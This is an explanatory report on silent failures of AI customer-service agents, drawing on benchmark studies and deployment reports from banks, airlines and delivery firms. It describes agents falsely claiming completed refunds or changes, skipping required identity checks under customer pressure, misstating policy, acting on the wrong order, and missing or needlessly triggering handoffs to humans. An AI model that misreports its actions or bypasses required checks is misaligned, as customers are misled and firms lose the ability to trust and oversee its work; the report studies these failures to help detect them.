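# Silent failures of AI customer-service agents on rare cases, and why firms miss them

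## What is a silent failure in automated customer service?

A silent failure is a support ticket that an AI customer-service agent closes wrongly without any signal of the mistake reaching the firm. The agent is software built around a large language model. It talks with customers, looks up rules and account records, and in many deployments takes actions such as replacing a bank card or paying a refund. Older chatbots followed a fixed menu, whereas an agent's model chooses each next step. An agent can also close a ticket by itself, and no employee then reads the conversation unless something prompts them to.

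Firms already leave many tickets to automation. Airbnb said it resolved about 40% of customer issues without a human in the third quarter of 2026, up from one-third in the second, according to The Straits Times' *Airbnb lifts annual revenue growth forecast on resilient global travel demand* (2026). The share can be much higher on narrower topics. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about a bank's referral program. Over four weeks in September and October 2026, between 84.4% and 87.8% of its conversations (weekly averages) closed without a human support worker. Both are the firms' own figures. In a poll of more than 2,500 industry leaders by Sinch, a company that sells customer-messaging services, nearly two-thirds said they had agents running, but 74% said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-facing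 one, according to ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*.

### One ticket, from message to closure

Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, runs an agent that handles a common question from customers, which is where their card is. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's parts in enough detail to follow a ticket through it. Suppose a customer writes that her new card has not arrived and mentions that she moved house in March.

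The model receives her message along with instructions on conduct, descriptions of the available tools, notes on what the conversation has established so far, and a "routine", which is the bank's written procedure for operators rewritten as ordered steps. It then works in a loop, either calling a tool or writing to the customer on each turn. One tool returns her profile and address, and another returns the tracking status and expected delivery date. The agent compares the status with the expected timeline and asks questions that depend on the type of address, such as whether there is a concierge or whether it is a PO box. If that does not settle the matter, the agent offers a replacement, and a third tool orders one to the same address or a new one. The instructions allow the agent to confirm an outcome only after the tool has returned an explicit success.

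After the agent replies, the conversation either ends or goes to an operator. Nubank's agent transfers the customer when the request falls outside its routines, when it cannot retrieve the data it needs, or when it has low confidence in its proposed answer.

Software detects many of the failures that can occur along this path. In the referral agent, the surrounding program rejects a tool call with an unknown identifier, a third identical tool call, and a final answer in the wrong format. After a rejection, the model gets a hint and one chance to correct itself. If it is rejected again, the run ends and the system records a model failure.

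These are all checks of form. Now suppose Nubank's agent orders the replacement to the address on file, the one the customer left in March. The address is well formed, the tool returns a success, and the agent accurately reports that a new card is on its way. Every check passes, including the rule about explicit success, and the ticket closes. The same split runs through every step:

| Step | What normally raises an error | What normally does not |
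| --- | --- | --- |
| Message | The model service is down | The agent misreads the request |
| Rules | The agent asks for a document that does not exist | The document is out of date, or lacks the rule that applies |
| Customer records | The database times out | The search comes back empty, or returns an old address |
| Tool call | An argument is invalid | A valid argument is the wrong one |
| Reply | The output breaks the required format | A well-formed sentence is false |
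| Closure or handoff | The run stops with no outcome | The agent closes a ticket that an operator should have had |

Empty results show why the cases in the right-hand column are hard to eliminate. Stoianov and colleagues specify that a missing record "is not an error". The tool returns nothing, and the system logs the absence separately. This seems sensible, since many customers have no record of a given kind, but the model must then infer what the empty result means. In a referral program, it can mean that the friend never applied or that they applied on the website without using the referral link, and each case needs a different answer.

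The fault can also lie in a tool that the agent calls through an API, the interface one program uses to call another. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) distinguishes ordinary broken tool calls, which produce an error, a timeout or malformed data, from "silent API failures", which show none of these signs and leave the agent reasoning from a bad result that looks good.

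### What counts, and what does not

A silent failure, such as the misaddressed card, meets two conditions. First, the customer's need went unmet, the answer was wrong, or the agent broke a rule. Second, the agent closed the ticket with no error, refusal, handoff or alert that would let the firm know.

Several similar events meet only one of these two conditions, or neither. If the run crashes halfway, the customer's need goes unmet, but the crash leaves a record. If the agent admits that it cannot find the tracking data and passes the customer to an operator, that is an honest failure. Advani (2026) introduces this term in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* and contrasts it with false success, a silent failure in which the agent reports a completed action that the firm's records do not show. A handoff need not be a failure, because the referral agent is designed to hand over when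 a customer asks for an operator or when the request needs authority that the agent lacks. Nor is it a failure if the agent correctly tells a customer that her card will take five more days and she gives the conversation the lowest possible rating.

Some failures are hard to classify as either honest or silent. Advani sorted 1,730 failed runs from simulated customer-service tasks by the wording of the agent's last message. About a fifth fitted neither label, because the message contained both a claim of completion and an admission of failure, or neither. For example, an agent might admit that it cannot change an address but falsely say that it has issued a refund.

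*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) uses "silent failure" more narrowly, for cases in which part of the system registered an error but no person received word of it in a usable form. This definition comes from the idea of gray failure in cloud computing, where a component degrades while its monitor still reports it as healthy. The misaddressed card would not qualify under Wu's definition, because no part of the bank's software registered an error. For customer service the broader definition is more useful, because the firm is equally uninformed whether or not its software registered the error.

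The customer waiting for her card has every reason to think the matter is settled until the card fails to arrive. Even then, the bank has no reason to suspect a problem unless she writes again and somebody connects the two conversations. A commentary in Fortune (2026) holds that failure is "immediate and visible" when customers deal directly with an agent, which is true when an agent loops or insults people but not in a case like hers.

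### Hard cases

If the agent gives a wrong refund deadline to a customer who has already decided to keep the product, the error does no harm. The closed case still counts as a silent failure, because the answer was wrong and the next customer who gets it may rely on it. Whether an error causes harm depends partly on luck, so a failure rate that leaves out harmless errors understates how often the agent is wrong. Severity should be recorded separately. In reviews by Stoianov and colleagues, assessors marked unsupported factual claims whether or not the error was critical, meaning serious under the firm's own rules.

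A failure that the customer reports three weeks later is harder to classify, since by then the firm does know. The cleanest approach is to call the failure silent if the firm didn't know about it when the case closed, and to record separately how long it went unnoticed. In the 22 incidents that Wu documented, the silent phase lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. Those incidents all come from one personal-assistant system with a single human operator, so the range is weak evidence about support desks. Wu also recommends that incident reports state how long a failure went unnoticed and who noticed it, which is useful for support desks too. Wu points out that a collection of this kind can contain only failures that somebody eventually found, and the same is true of any firm's complaint file.

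Then there is the refund that the agent grants against policy to a customer who is delighted with it. Her need is met, she will not complain, and she may well leave a top rating. It is a silent failure all the same, because the agent broke a rule and the firm does not know that it paid out. One might object that a good operator would have bent the rule too. If the policy gives operators and agents that discretion, no rule was broken and the case falls outside the definition. If it does not, the firm has lost money through a decision that nobody there made. (The case differs from "corrupt success", where the end result is correct but the agent skipped a required step, such as an identity check, on the way to it.)

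### Two senses of "edge case"

People who build agents use "edge case" to mean either a request that is rare in the firm's traffic or one that the firm's written rules or tests do not cover.

An agent can be well prepared for a rare request. The referral agent, for example, has a tool for finding an application that was never linked to the friend who made it. In a trial, the agent called this tool in only 2.0% of conversations. The tool searches the bank's records and returns a reply template, including the outcome and deadlines, for the agent to quote word for word.

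The reverse also happens. The bank's rule is that a customer's status updates within 96 hours of completing a promotion's requirements. Operators had been telling customers about such a period, but the agent's knowledge base did not contain the rule until a review of old operator replies exposed the gap and an editor added it. Waiting for a status to change is an ordinary part of any referral offer, so the question is unlikely to be an unusual one. Gaps like this seem to be common. Even after the revision, an automated check found that about a quarter of 8,680 factual claims in operators' replies lacked full support in the sources available to the agent. Roughly half of the unsupported claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records rather than missing rules. (The check raises a good many false alarms, so the true share is probably lower.)

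Combinations of conditions make up a large part of the cases that no routine covers. The customer with the missing card may well be one of these cases. A bank can have a routine for late cards and another for changes of address, both ordinary events, but none for a late card whose owner has moved.

Rare request types are more likely to be missing from tests. Stoianov and colleagues randomly selected 500 conversations that operators had handled for their main offline test set. A request type that makes up one in a thousand such conversations has about a 61% chance of being absent from a sample that size.

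### The operational measures

*Closure rate* is the share of conversations that close without an operator. Firms also call it automation, containment or self-service rate. *Resolution* means that the customer's problem was in fact solved, and a closure does not establish that, as Stoianov and colleagues say outright. The two are easy to run together. Gupta and colleagues define self-service rate as the share of support needs "resolved" without escalation to a human. A log can show that no escalation took place, but it takes other evidence to show that the need went away. (Software vendors' definitions of a resolution differ again.)

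*CSAT*, the customer satisfaction score, comes from a short survey after the conversation, typically a rating on a scale. It records how the customer felt at that moment, so the customer with the misaddressed card could honestly give a high score. *Repeat contact* is the share of cases in which the same customer returns within a set period, and it depends heavily on the period chosen. In the referral agent's trial, it was 21.9% within 24 hours and 39.8% within five days.

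A check for failures can be measured by its *recall*, the share of real failures that it flags, and its *precision*, the share of flagged items that are real failures. The automated check on operators' replies had a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.66 on 100 test examples, so it missed about one real gap in ten, and about a third of its flags were false alarms. Its developers accepted the false alarms to miss fewer gaps.

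A *confidence interval* is the range of true rates compatible with a sample, at a stated level such as 95%. Assessors reviewed 722 segments of the referral agent's conversations and found critical errors in five of them (0.7%). The 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 1.6%, so the true rate could plausibly be more than twice the observed rate. The interval accounts for chance in which segments were sampled, but not for errors the assessors overlooked.

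### Three denominators for the same failures

A silent-failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 conversations in a week, hands 200 to human operators and closes the other 800. It closes 40 of those 800 wrongly. Ten of the 40 leave some trace in the firm's systems, such as a failed database write that triggers an alert an hour later, and the other 30 leave none.

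| Silent failures as a share of | Calculation | Rate | What the rate describes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All conversations | 30 / 1,000 | 3.0% | How much of the total traffic ends this way |
| Tickets the agent closed | 30 / 800 | 3.75% | How far a closed ticket can be trusted |
| Wrong closures | 30 / 40 | 75% | How much of what goes wrong escapes notice |

The three rates can move independently. If the agent handed over 400 conversations instead of 200 and still produced 30 silent failures, these would remain 3.0% of conversations but rise to 5.0% of closures. If the firm improved its alerts so that 20 of the 40 wrong closures left a trace, the silent share of wrong closures would fall from 75% to 50%, although the agent would be making as many mistakes as before.

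*MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for systems in which several language-model agents work together, classes 75.17% of failures as silent. That percentage is of failures, not of all tasks, so it is comparable to the 75% in the invented example.

An average over all request types can also hide a high rate of silent failure on rare requests. Suppose 50 of the 800 closures concern one unusual kind of request, and 15 of the 30 silent failures are among them. The agent then fails silently on 30% of those closures and 2% of the rest, while the overall rate is still 3.75%.

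## How can an agent get a ticket wrong without any error signal?

The firm's software often does not make the comparison that would expose an agent's mistake, such as checking the order the agent looked up against the one the customer meant. Mistakes can go undetected in at least six ways, and a single ticket can involve more than one.

### Claiming an action that never happened

Advani gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated her reservation and refunded $686 to her card, when the database has no record of it. Every step before such a message can be correct. The agent looks up the reservation, works out the amount and asks the customer to confirm. She says yes, and the agent writes the closing message without calling the refund tool. The log contains only successful lookups, because the tool can return an error only if the agent calls it.

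*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports that GPT-5 repeatedly agreed to an action after the customer had confirmed it, then did not issue the tool call. Voice agents make the same mistake. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated phone calls, describes fourteen cases in which the agent made a claim that no tool output supported, and four in which the claim contradicted an output the agent had received. In nine more, the agent spoke too early or misdescribed the existing situation.

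Longer reasoning does not reliably prevent false claims of success. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, one of the models in Advani's sample, writes out its reasoning before it answers. In its false successes this text averaged 1,274 characters, against 486 for the other models, but it consisted of arguments that the action should have worked, with no check of whether it had. This evidence comes from one model on one set of tasks. In a typical false success on a second set of tasks, which involved simulated shopping, payment and music apps, the agent made a series of lookups and then directly claimed to have completed the task.

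It is less clear why models do this. In most written conversations, a confirmation follows a customer's "yes", so the confirming sentence may be the most likely continuation whether or not the model made a tool call in between. This explanation fits the pattern, but it is a conjecture.

### Reaching the right result by a forbidden route

Suppose a bank requires its agent to verify a caller's identity before cancelling a card. A caller says he is about to board a plane and has no time for questions, so the agent cancels the card without verifying him. The database now shows a cancelled card, just as it would if the agent had checked. Nobody complains because the caller was the owner, but the agent could later cancel a card for a hurried caller who isn't.

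Cao and colleagues looked for this kind of corrupt success in τ-bench, a test in which a language model plays the customer of an airline or an online shop. They compared four pairs of things in each conversation:

- what the agent did, and what the policy allows
- what the agent told the customer about the policy, and what the policy says
- what the agent claimed to have done, and the tools it called
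- the data the agent gave the customer, and the data the tools returned

They also checked whether the agent had respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every direct question. A run that ended with the correct database but failed any of these tests counted as a corrupt success. The term covers skipped identity checks, and also correct refunds that came with a false statement about the refund rules. GPT-5 graded the runs, and the researchers then read all 131 airline cases it had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. In some of the rejected cases, GPT-5 had flagged a word choice, such as "forfeited" instead of "non-refundable".

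Pressure from the customer seems to make agents more likely to skip steps. In *VAmoS Bench*, agents succeeded on only 13 of 33 calls in which an impatient caller tried to skip a required offer. The conversations stayed fluent even when agents failed to follow the required order of steps.

Some procedures may be formalities, and a firm may lose little when an agent skips them. Cao and colleagues partly concede this, because their test treats all violations as equally disqualifying. A firm that used the test would want to weight a skipped identity check far above a loosely worded sentence about fees. To do so, it would first have to know which of the two had happened, and the final state of the database doesn't show that.

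### Receiving an empty or misunderstood result

Tools can also mislead an agent that does everything asked of it. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent four searches to a commercial database of people and their employers. All four asked for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees and differed only in spelling and format.

| Job level sent | Company size sent | Records returned |
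| --- | --- | --- |
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | left out | 160,884 |

All four responses had a status code indicating success. The service uses the term "vp", but its published interface description says only that the job level is text, so a request with "vice_president" passes the format check. The search finds no record with that job level and returns an empty list, which is also the correct response when no such person exists. No field in the response shows the agent whether the list is empty because nobody matched or because the query used an invalid job level.

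The wrongly formatted company size caused a different fault. The server dropped the condition it could not read and ran a broader search, so the count is the same as for a search with no company size. This is arguably worse, because an empty list might alert an agent to the error, while 160,884 plausible records probably won't.

The same thing could easily happen at a support desk. If a courier's system files missing parcels under "exception" and the agent searches for "lost", the agent will tell the customer that none of her parcels are missing.

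Li and colleagues measured how common the conditions for this are by auditing 721,320 parameters (the fields a caller can fill in) across 2,501 public interface documents. Only 7.5% of the parameters had a list of permitted values, and 15.2% had any restriction that software could check. In 40.1% of the documents, at least one restriction appeared only in a sentence written for human readers.

The researchers then sent altered values to live services from 27 vendors. All 111 scored calls returned an explicit error when software could check the restriction, but 44 of 61 failed silently when the restriction was stated only in prose. Nearly all the explicit errors came from a validator that sits in front of the vendors' services and can enforce only what the interface description declares.

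The researchers then gave twelve language models ordinary tasks. One field accepted eighteen terms, but its description gave only one of them as an example. The models tried to fill this field 88 times and got it wrong every time. After the researchers put the full list into the machine-readable description, the models failed in 0 of 89 attempts, so the fault came from the incomplete description, not the choice of model.

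Of the complete runs, 94 ended with zero records. The agents detected the problem in 12% of these, meaning they tried another value, but they never repaired it. One agent looking for information security staff tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the term the service accepts is "it". In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that nothing of the kind existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. In comparison runs where the service returned real records, the agents did not claim that the data were absent.

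These percentages describe what happens after a silent fault, not how often one occurs. The researchers picked fields whose vocabulary they knew was enforced but only partly published. When they repeated the experiment with two more vendors, none of the 355 tool calls returned a silent empty result. Most of the answers in the 94 runs were hedged to some degree, and an unhedged false negative occurred in 28%. The services sold commercial data, whereas a support agent mostly uses its own firm's order and account systems, which may be documented better or worse. The researchers also work for or with Monid, the company through which they reached the vendors. They disclose this and ran the audit on public documents so that it would not depend on Monid's own.

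One of the two additional vendors had a fault that is even harder to detect. Its description of a car search listed only the values "used" and "new", although the system also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified cars, the models sent "used" in all 23 attempts and got back a list of plausible cars of the wrong kind. Catching this error would require checking the search against the customer's request.

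### Stating a rule that is wrong for the case

An agent can find the right rule and still give the wrong answer. Stoianov and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed example from their referral program. The agent retrieves the 96-hour rule for status updates and tells the customer that her bonus will arrive within 96 hours. The search worked and the number is correct, but the rule doesn't cover payments. In their other example, the agent promises a bonus within eight days, a deadline that appears in no source.

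Part of the explanation may be the material agents learn from. Records of past conversations are an obvious thing to imitate because they show how experienced operators answer customers. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims in operators' replies and could fully verify only 74.8% of them from the sources available to the agent.

The other quarter of the claims may still be true, because operators can open internal records and notes that the agent cannot. Besides the claims that depended on missing or incomplete customer records, about 580 concerned general rules missing from the agent's documents, and about 480 concerned service decisions, such as whether the bank can reconsider a refusal. In a manual review, operators seemed to be wrong in at most about 5% of the examples, but nobody measured their error rate for the whole collection.

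These true statements become a problem when a model learns to imitate them. Say an operator opens a customer's file, sees that her bonus is due on Friday and tells her so. The training example contains the conversation and the reply but not the file. A model trained on many such examples learns that customers who ask about a late bonus get a date. Once deployed, it may give a date too, but it has nothing to read the date from, so it is guessing in the same words the operator used to report a fact.

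An experiment by Stoianov and colleagues gives this account some support. They trained two versions of the agent with a reward for covering what operators had said and for staying within the evidence. The first version got credit for matching any operator claim, and the second only for matching verified ones. A language-model judge found unsupported or rule-breaking statements in 39.1% of the first version's text answers and 32.5% of the second's. But the second version also addressed the customer's need less often, in 68.3% of outcomes compared with 72.6% for the first. Unverifiable examples seem to do some harm, but they don't explain most of the wrong statements.

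Bad search doesn't explain the errors either. For 207 conversations that depended on the bank's rules, the researchers replaced the final agent's search results with the correct passages, and the share of flagged answers only went from 8.3% to 8.2%. On the full test, the judge flagged 8.0% of this agent's answers for distorting the evidence and only 0.8% for bringing in outside knowledge. So the agent usually erred by misreading or stretching a rule it had found. The agents on τ-bench also made this kind of error. They had the policy in their instructions throughout, but misstatements of it still made up between 26% and 48% of the violations that Cao and colleagues found in corrupt successes, depending on the model.

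Rules also go out of date. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a food-delivery support agent at Meituan whose written procedures, tool formats and instructions all change while it is in service. Behavior that was correct last week can be wrong today, even if the model and the customer's question are the same. An agent can also quote a rule accurately but leave out an exception. For example, it might tell a customer she has 30 days to return her purchase without mentioning that the rule excludes opened software, which is what she bought.

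### Working on the wrong order or account

In a real conversation from the report by Jiang and colleagues, an agent was attached to the wrong order. On 1 August 2026, a customer in Saudi Arabia wrote that the service had taken payment for an order but had not confirmed it. The agent asked which order, and the app suggested one from a shop identified in the report as Merchant B. The customer replied that the order was from Merchant A.

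The agent looked up the Merchant B order anyway. It reported that this order was complete and delivered, with no refund request, and asked for an order number if this was the wrong one. The customer objected that the new order was for desserts from Merchant A. The agent acknowledged the correction but then showed the order card for Merchant B again, now marked as confirmed. The customer pressed the button to confirm it. The agent then referred the customer to a human specialist without ever checking the Merchant A order.

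The lookups all worked, and what the agent said about the Merchant B order was accurate. The written procedure forbids the agent to reuse an earlier order's result once the customer has said it is the wrong order, but the agent did so and no check stopped it. This may not be entirely the model's fault, because the tool that identifies the current order kept returning the Merchant B order even after the customer's correction.

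Reviewers classed this conversation as a confirmed failure, but it was not a silent one in the sense used here, because it ended in a handoff. It would have been silent if the customer had accepted the first answer and left. Reviewers judged a similar conversation from the same day to be correct. It also had a frustrated customer and an order card from the wrong merchant, but the agent made no claim about the wrong order and offered the card only as a suggestion for the customer to confirm. An automatic alarm for mismatched merchants would have wrongly flagged that conversation.

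Cao and colleagues tested whether agents referred to the account of the logged-in customer, and all three of their models scored perfectly. This is some reassurance that agents don't mix up customers. But the two orders in the Meituan case apparently belonged to the same customer, so that conversation would have passed this kind of test too.

### Missing a handoff

In the referral program, an unresolved dispute is one of the triggers for a handoff, for example when the customer rejects the agent's explanation. A customer might dispute a refused bonus. The agent explains the rule, she says it does not apply to her, and the agent explains it again in friendlier words. She gives up and stops replying, and the ticket closes. No tool has failed, because the agent's mistake was not handing off the ticket.

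A missed handoff can even look like a real one. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into automatic checks, includes a test for whether a reply connects the customer with a person. A live transfer or a ticket that a human specialist will handle counts, but a phone number, an email address or a link to the general support page does not. An agent that offers only a phone number leaves the customer to find help elsewhere, and someone reading the log carelessly could mistake that for an escalation.

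An agent can also end a conversation by offering money without resolving the complaint. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, simulated complaints in which the customer reveals the circumstances bit by bit, depending on how the agent responds. Agents often offered compensation before they understood the complaint, and they did substantially better when they had all the customer's information from the start. The simulated customers frequently accepted poor handling, so a firm that looked only at agreement would see little wrong. In the retail scenarios, Llama 3.3 70B reached agreement in 82% of cases, but its average quality score was only 2.67 out of 5.

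Models differ widely in how readily they give up on a task, at least in programming. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents obstacles they could not remove. Kimi K2.5 escalated in 82.0% of these runs and Qwen 30B in 19.7%. Support work may differ, but a firm that switches models should not assume that handoff behavior will stay the same.

An agent can also get a ticket wrong by handing it off needlessly. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated customers with different temperaments, shows that customers who keep talking after the agent's decision can push it into an unnecessary transfer. When a handoff was available, 179 of 574 conversations with one such type of customer ended in one, and 152 of those 179 were wrong endings. For a neutral customer, the handoff rate was 3.8%. In a more extreme case, one training method accidentally taught Jiang and colleagues'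 agent to transfer every customer to an operator immediately, and the agent succeeded in 15.1% of its simulated cases. Training an agent out of this habit could well make it miss more necessary handoffs, though these studies do not measure that trade-off.

Handing a customer to a human too late also does some of the same harm as never doing so. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, found that operators were much less able to restore service quality once a customer's frustration had built up. When operators stepped in on their own initiative, they could resolve the problem and undo part of the damage.

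### Why rare cases invite these faults

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary requests, so the link to rare ones is partly an inference. The reasoning is that when an agent lacks information, it tends to fill the gap with the usual answer, which fits common requests better than rare ones. Li and colleagues saw such guesses both succeed and fail. One service listed no permitted values for its language field, yet every model sent the right two-letter codes because these follow a widely known standard. When the values came from one vendor's own vocabulary, guessing failed every time.

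There is fairly direct evidence that agents skip checks that no rule requires. In *PersonaChatBench*, a self-doubting customer corrects herself, perhaps wrongly, and the agent should check the record. When the policy already required this check, the agent met the customer's need in 108 of 126 conversations (86%). On the other tasks it did so in only 208 of 809 (26%), because it accepted the correction without checking. The two groups of tasks differ in other ways, so the rule may not explain the whole gap.

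Rare requests are plausibly more likely to lack a rule, because editors cannot add a rule for a situation that nobody has shown them, and a sample of replies can miss rare requests just as tests often do. Stoianov and colleagues looked for gaps in 2,760 operator replies. If those replies were a random sample, a request type that accounts for one in 10,000 would have had about a 76% chance of not appearing among them.

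Agents fail more often when a request combines several conditions. In *VAmoS Bench*, voice agents completed 65.8% of simple calls but only 52.2% of complex ones, which involve, for example, several cards or a database that changes during the call. Every agent tested did worst on complex calls. These results don't show how many of the additional failures were silent, because a call also counts as incomplete when the agent admits it can't help.

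*Changed policies.* Jiang and colleagues train their agent on failures from several versions of the company's procedures, so that it learns to follow whichever version it receives. They acknowledge that they argue for this benefit without measuring it, and that they have not yet quantified how well a deployed agent follows a revision made after its training. The problem is probably worse for rare requests. If a revision breaks the answer to a common question, somebody is likely to notice within days, but an error in an unusual case may not affect a customer for months.

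An agent may get a ticket wrong because its training data had few examples of that type of request. When Stoianov and colleagues halved the training data for one version of their agent, the share of flagged answers rose from 19.5% to 27.4%. They cut every type of request equally, so the result only suggests what happens to a type that was scarce to begin with. Jiang and colleagues state that training on past conversations leaves a quality gap concentrated in unusual situations, and they deliberately kept infrequent regions and scenarios in their training data.

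When agents failed in the simulated apps that Advani studied, however, they admitted it more often on hard tasks than on easy ones. Among failures in which the agent declared an outcome, 88.2% were false successes on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest, though these figures do not show how often agents failed overall. But a rare request is not necessarily hard. It may look just like a common one, as when a customer who has recently moved reports a missing card, and then the agent has no reason to doubt its answer.

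## How often do agents fail silently in benchmark tests?

Researchers can count silent failures in a benchmark because its designers define the correct outcome of every task in advance, and a program can compare that outcome with what the agent left in the database. At a live support desk, nobody knows how many closed tickets were handled wrongly. One widely used benchmark of this kind is τ²-bench, from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. It extends τ-bench, which Cao and colleagues used to look for corrupt successes.

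### How τ²-bench grades a conversation

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes three simulated businesses: an airline, an online shop and a phone company. Each has a database, a written policy and a set of software tools. The airline's database, for example, holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent gets six tools for looking things up and six for changing records. A second language model plays the customer and follows a script, which might be to move a flight to the next day and pay the difference with a particular gift card.

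The agent has to find the reservation, apply the policy and make the change. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that the correct changes would have produced. In the airline and shop tasks, the agent must also tell the customer certain facts, such as flight times, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026). In the phone company's tasks, however, the program checks only whether certain conditions hold at the end, such as whether the customer's phone has service.

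A convincing conversation is not enough to pass. For example, the run fails if the agent tells the customer that it has moved her flight but the reservation is unchanged.

### False successes in 9,876 runs

Advani collected runs from τ²-bench's public leaderboard, where developers submit their models' results. The runs came from eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of 9,876 complete runs, 1,730 failed.

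A program then sorted the failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "has been" or "you're all set" counted as a claim of completion. "I cannot", "I'm sorry" and "shall I proceed" counted as an admission that the task was unfinished. The program labelled a run a false success if the message contained only a claim, an honest failure if it contained only an admission, and ambiguous if it contained both or neither.

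| Outcome | Runs | Share of failures | Share of all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | 8,146 | – | 82.5% |
| False success | 616 | 35.6% | 6.2% |
| Honest failure | 753 | 43.5% | 7.6% |
| Ambiguous | 361 | 20.9% | 3.7% |

About one run in sixteen therefore ended in a false success. If every ambiguous run was also a false success, the rate would be 9.9%.

Sorting failures by phrases is crude, so Advani checked 200 of them by hand, half of which the program had labeled false successes and half honest failures. The human label matched the program's in 91.5% of cases. Most disagreements were over messages that mixed a claim with hedging. The check left out the ambiguous runs, so it doesn't narrow down where the true figure lies between 6.2% and 9.9%.

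Firms may never notice some of the honest failures. If an agent says "I cannot refund this ticket" when the policy allows the refund, the answer is wrong, but the run counts as an honest failure because of that phrase. The refusal is technically a signal, but a support desk that issues thousands of correct refusals a week has little reason to check this one.

The rate also differs sharply between the three businesses:

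| Business | Runs | Failures | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Online shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Phone company | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

(In the paper's text, the share of failures for the airline and the shop varies between 44% and 52%.) The overall 6.2% averages two very different rates, and it is this low because 41% of the runs came from the phone company. For an agent that mostly changes bookings and orders, 10% is more relevant.

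Models differ even more. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The share was 30% to 35% for the two Claude models and roughly 40% to 50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5. A model that seldom fails can have a high share and still mislead few customers, so these figures don't rank the models by silent failures per run.

The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. τ²-bench's standard set has 279 tasks, so if the submissions used that set, the 9,876 runs repeat each task about 35 times on average.

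### Failures that the test may have caused

An agent can fail a benchmark task without doing anything wrong. For *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and shop task in τ-bench and found that faulty tasks capped scores at roughly 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop, and that the faults persisted in τ²-bench. In one shop task, the answer key had the agent exchange a product for the identical product, although the policy required a different option. An agent that followed the policy would fail. If it then told the customer that her exchange "has been processed", Advani's program would count that true statement as a false success.

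Vague scripts can have the same effect. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 airline scripts and 53 of the 115 shop scripts lacked necessary detail. For instance, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the answer key accepts only one of them. An agent that charges the other card fails, even if it reports the payment accurately.

These faults can change scores greatly. GPT-5 passed 78.9% of runs on the corrected airline tasks, up from 45.3% on the originals, so more than half of its failures disappeared. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and Princeton uses only the other 26 for its main results. On March 18, 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench, which includes repairs to all three businesses. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement credits many of the repairs to outside audits, especially the one from Amazon,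 where Cuadron and colleagues work.

Simulated customers make mistakes too. Barres and colleagues had people review conversations turn by turn and found that the simulated customer had made the task impossible in 13% of airline conversations and 12% of shop conversations, for example by asking for something that contradicted the script. The agents in Advani's corpus failed about 22% of their airline runs. If the simulated customers in that corpus made tasks impossible as often, their errors could account for a large part of the failures.

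It is hard to tell how much these faults inflate the count of 616. The leaderboard agents passed 78% of their airline runs, above the 70% ceiling, so they can't have faced every fault in its original form. Some faults would also have added to the honest failures. In one airline task, the answer key called for a $150 certificate for a customer who did not qualify, so an agent that correctly said "I cannot" would have been counted as an honest failure. But the hand check might not have exposed a bad answer key, because it was meant to classify how the agent ended the conversation, so the 10% rate for the airline and the shop may well be too high.

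### Why is the phone company so different?

At the phone company, the simulated customer has tools too, and can switch airplane mode on and off, look at the status bar, and use about 28 other functions of a mock phone. If the agent wrongly says that mobile data is working again, the customer can check the phone and correct the agent. The airline's customer has no such tools and has to rely on what the agent says.

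A customer who can check the result may prevent false successes, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on one business and 15 cases. The phone company also differs from the airline and the shop in ways unrelated to this ability. A program generated its tasks and verified that each had a working solution, which should mean fewer faulty answer keys. Its simulated customer made errors of any kind in 16% of conversations, compared with 47% for the airline and 40% for the shop.

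The phrase list may also have contributed to the gap. Many of its phrases concern refunds, orders and reservations, and a sentence such as "your data should be working again" matches none of them. But the list cannot explain the whole gap. Even if every ambiguous phone-company failure were a false success, the phone company's share would rise only to 21%, less than half of the airline's.

Even if the explanation is right, it may not help with many ordinary support requests. A customer can test a phone connection while still talking to the agent, but usually can't see a refund until days after the ticket has closed.

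### Do agents fail more silently on hard tasks?

In AppWorld, the set of simulated apps that Advani also studied, false successes fell from 88.2% of failures on the easiest tasks to 70.1% on the hardest. One might have expected their share to rise, because a confused agent would be more likely to bluff. Agents in AppWorld write code to operate the apps and finish by recording "success" or "fail" in a database, so the labels don't depend on how the agent phrases anything. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024.

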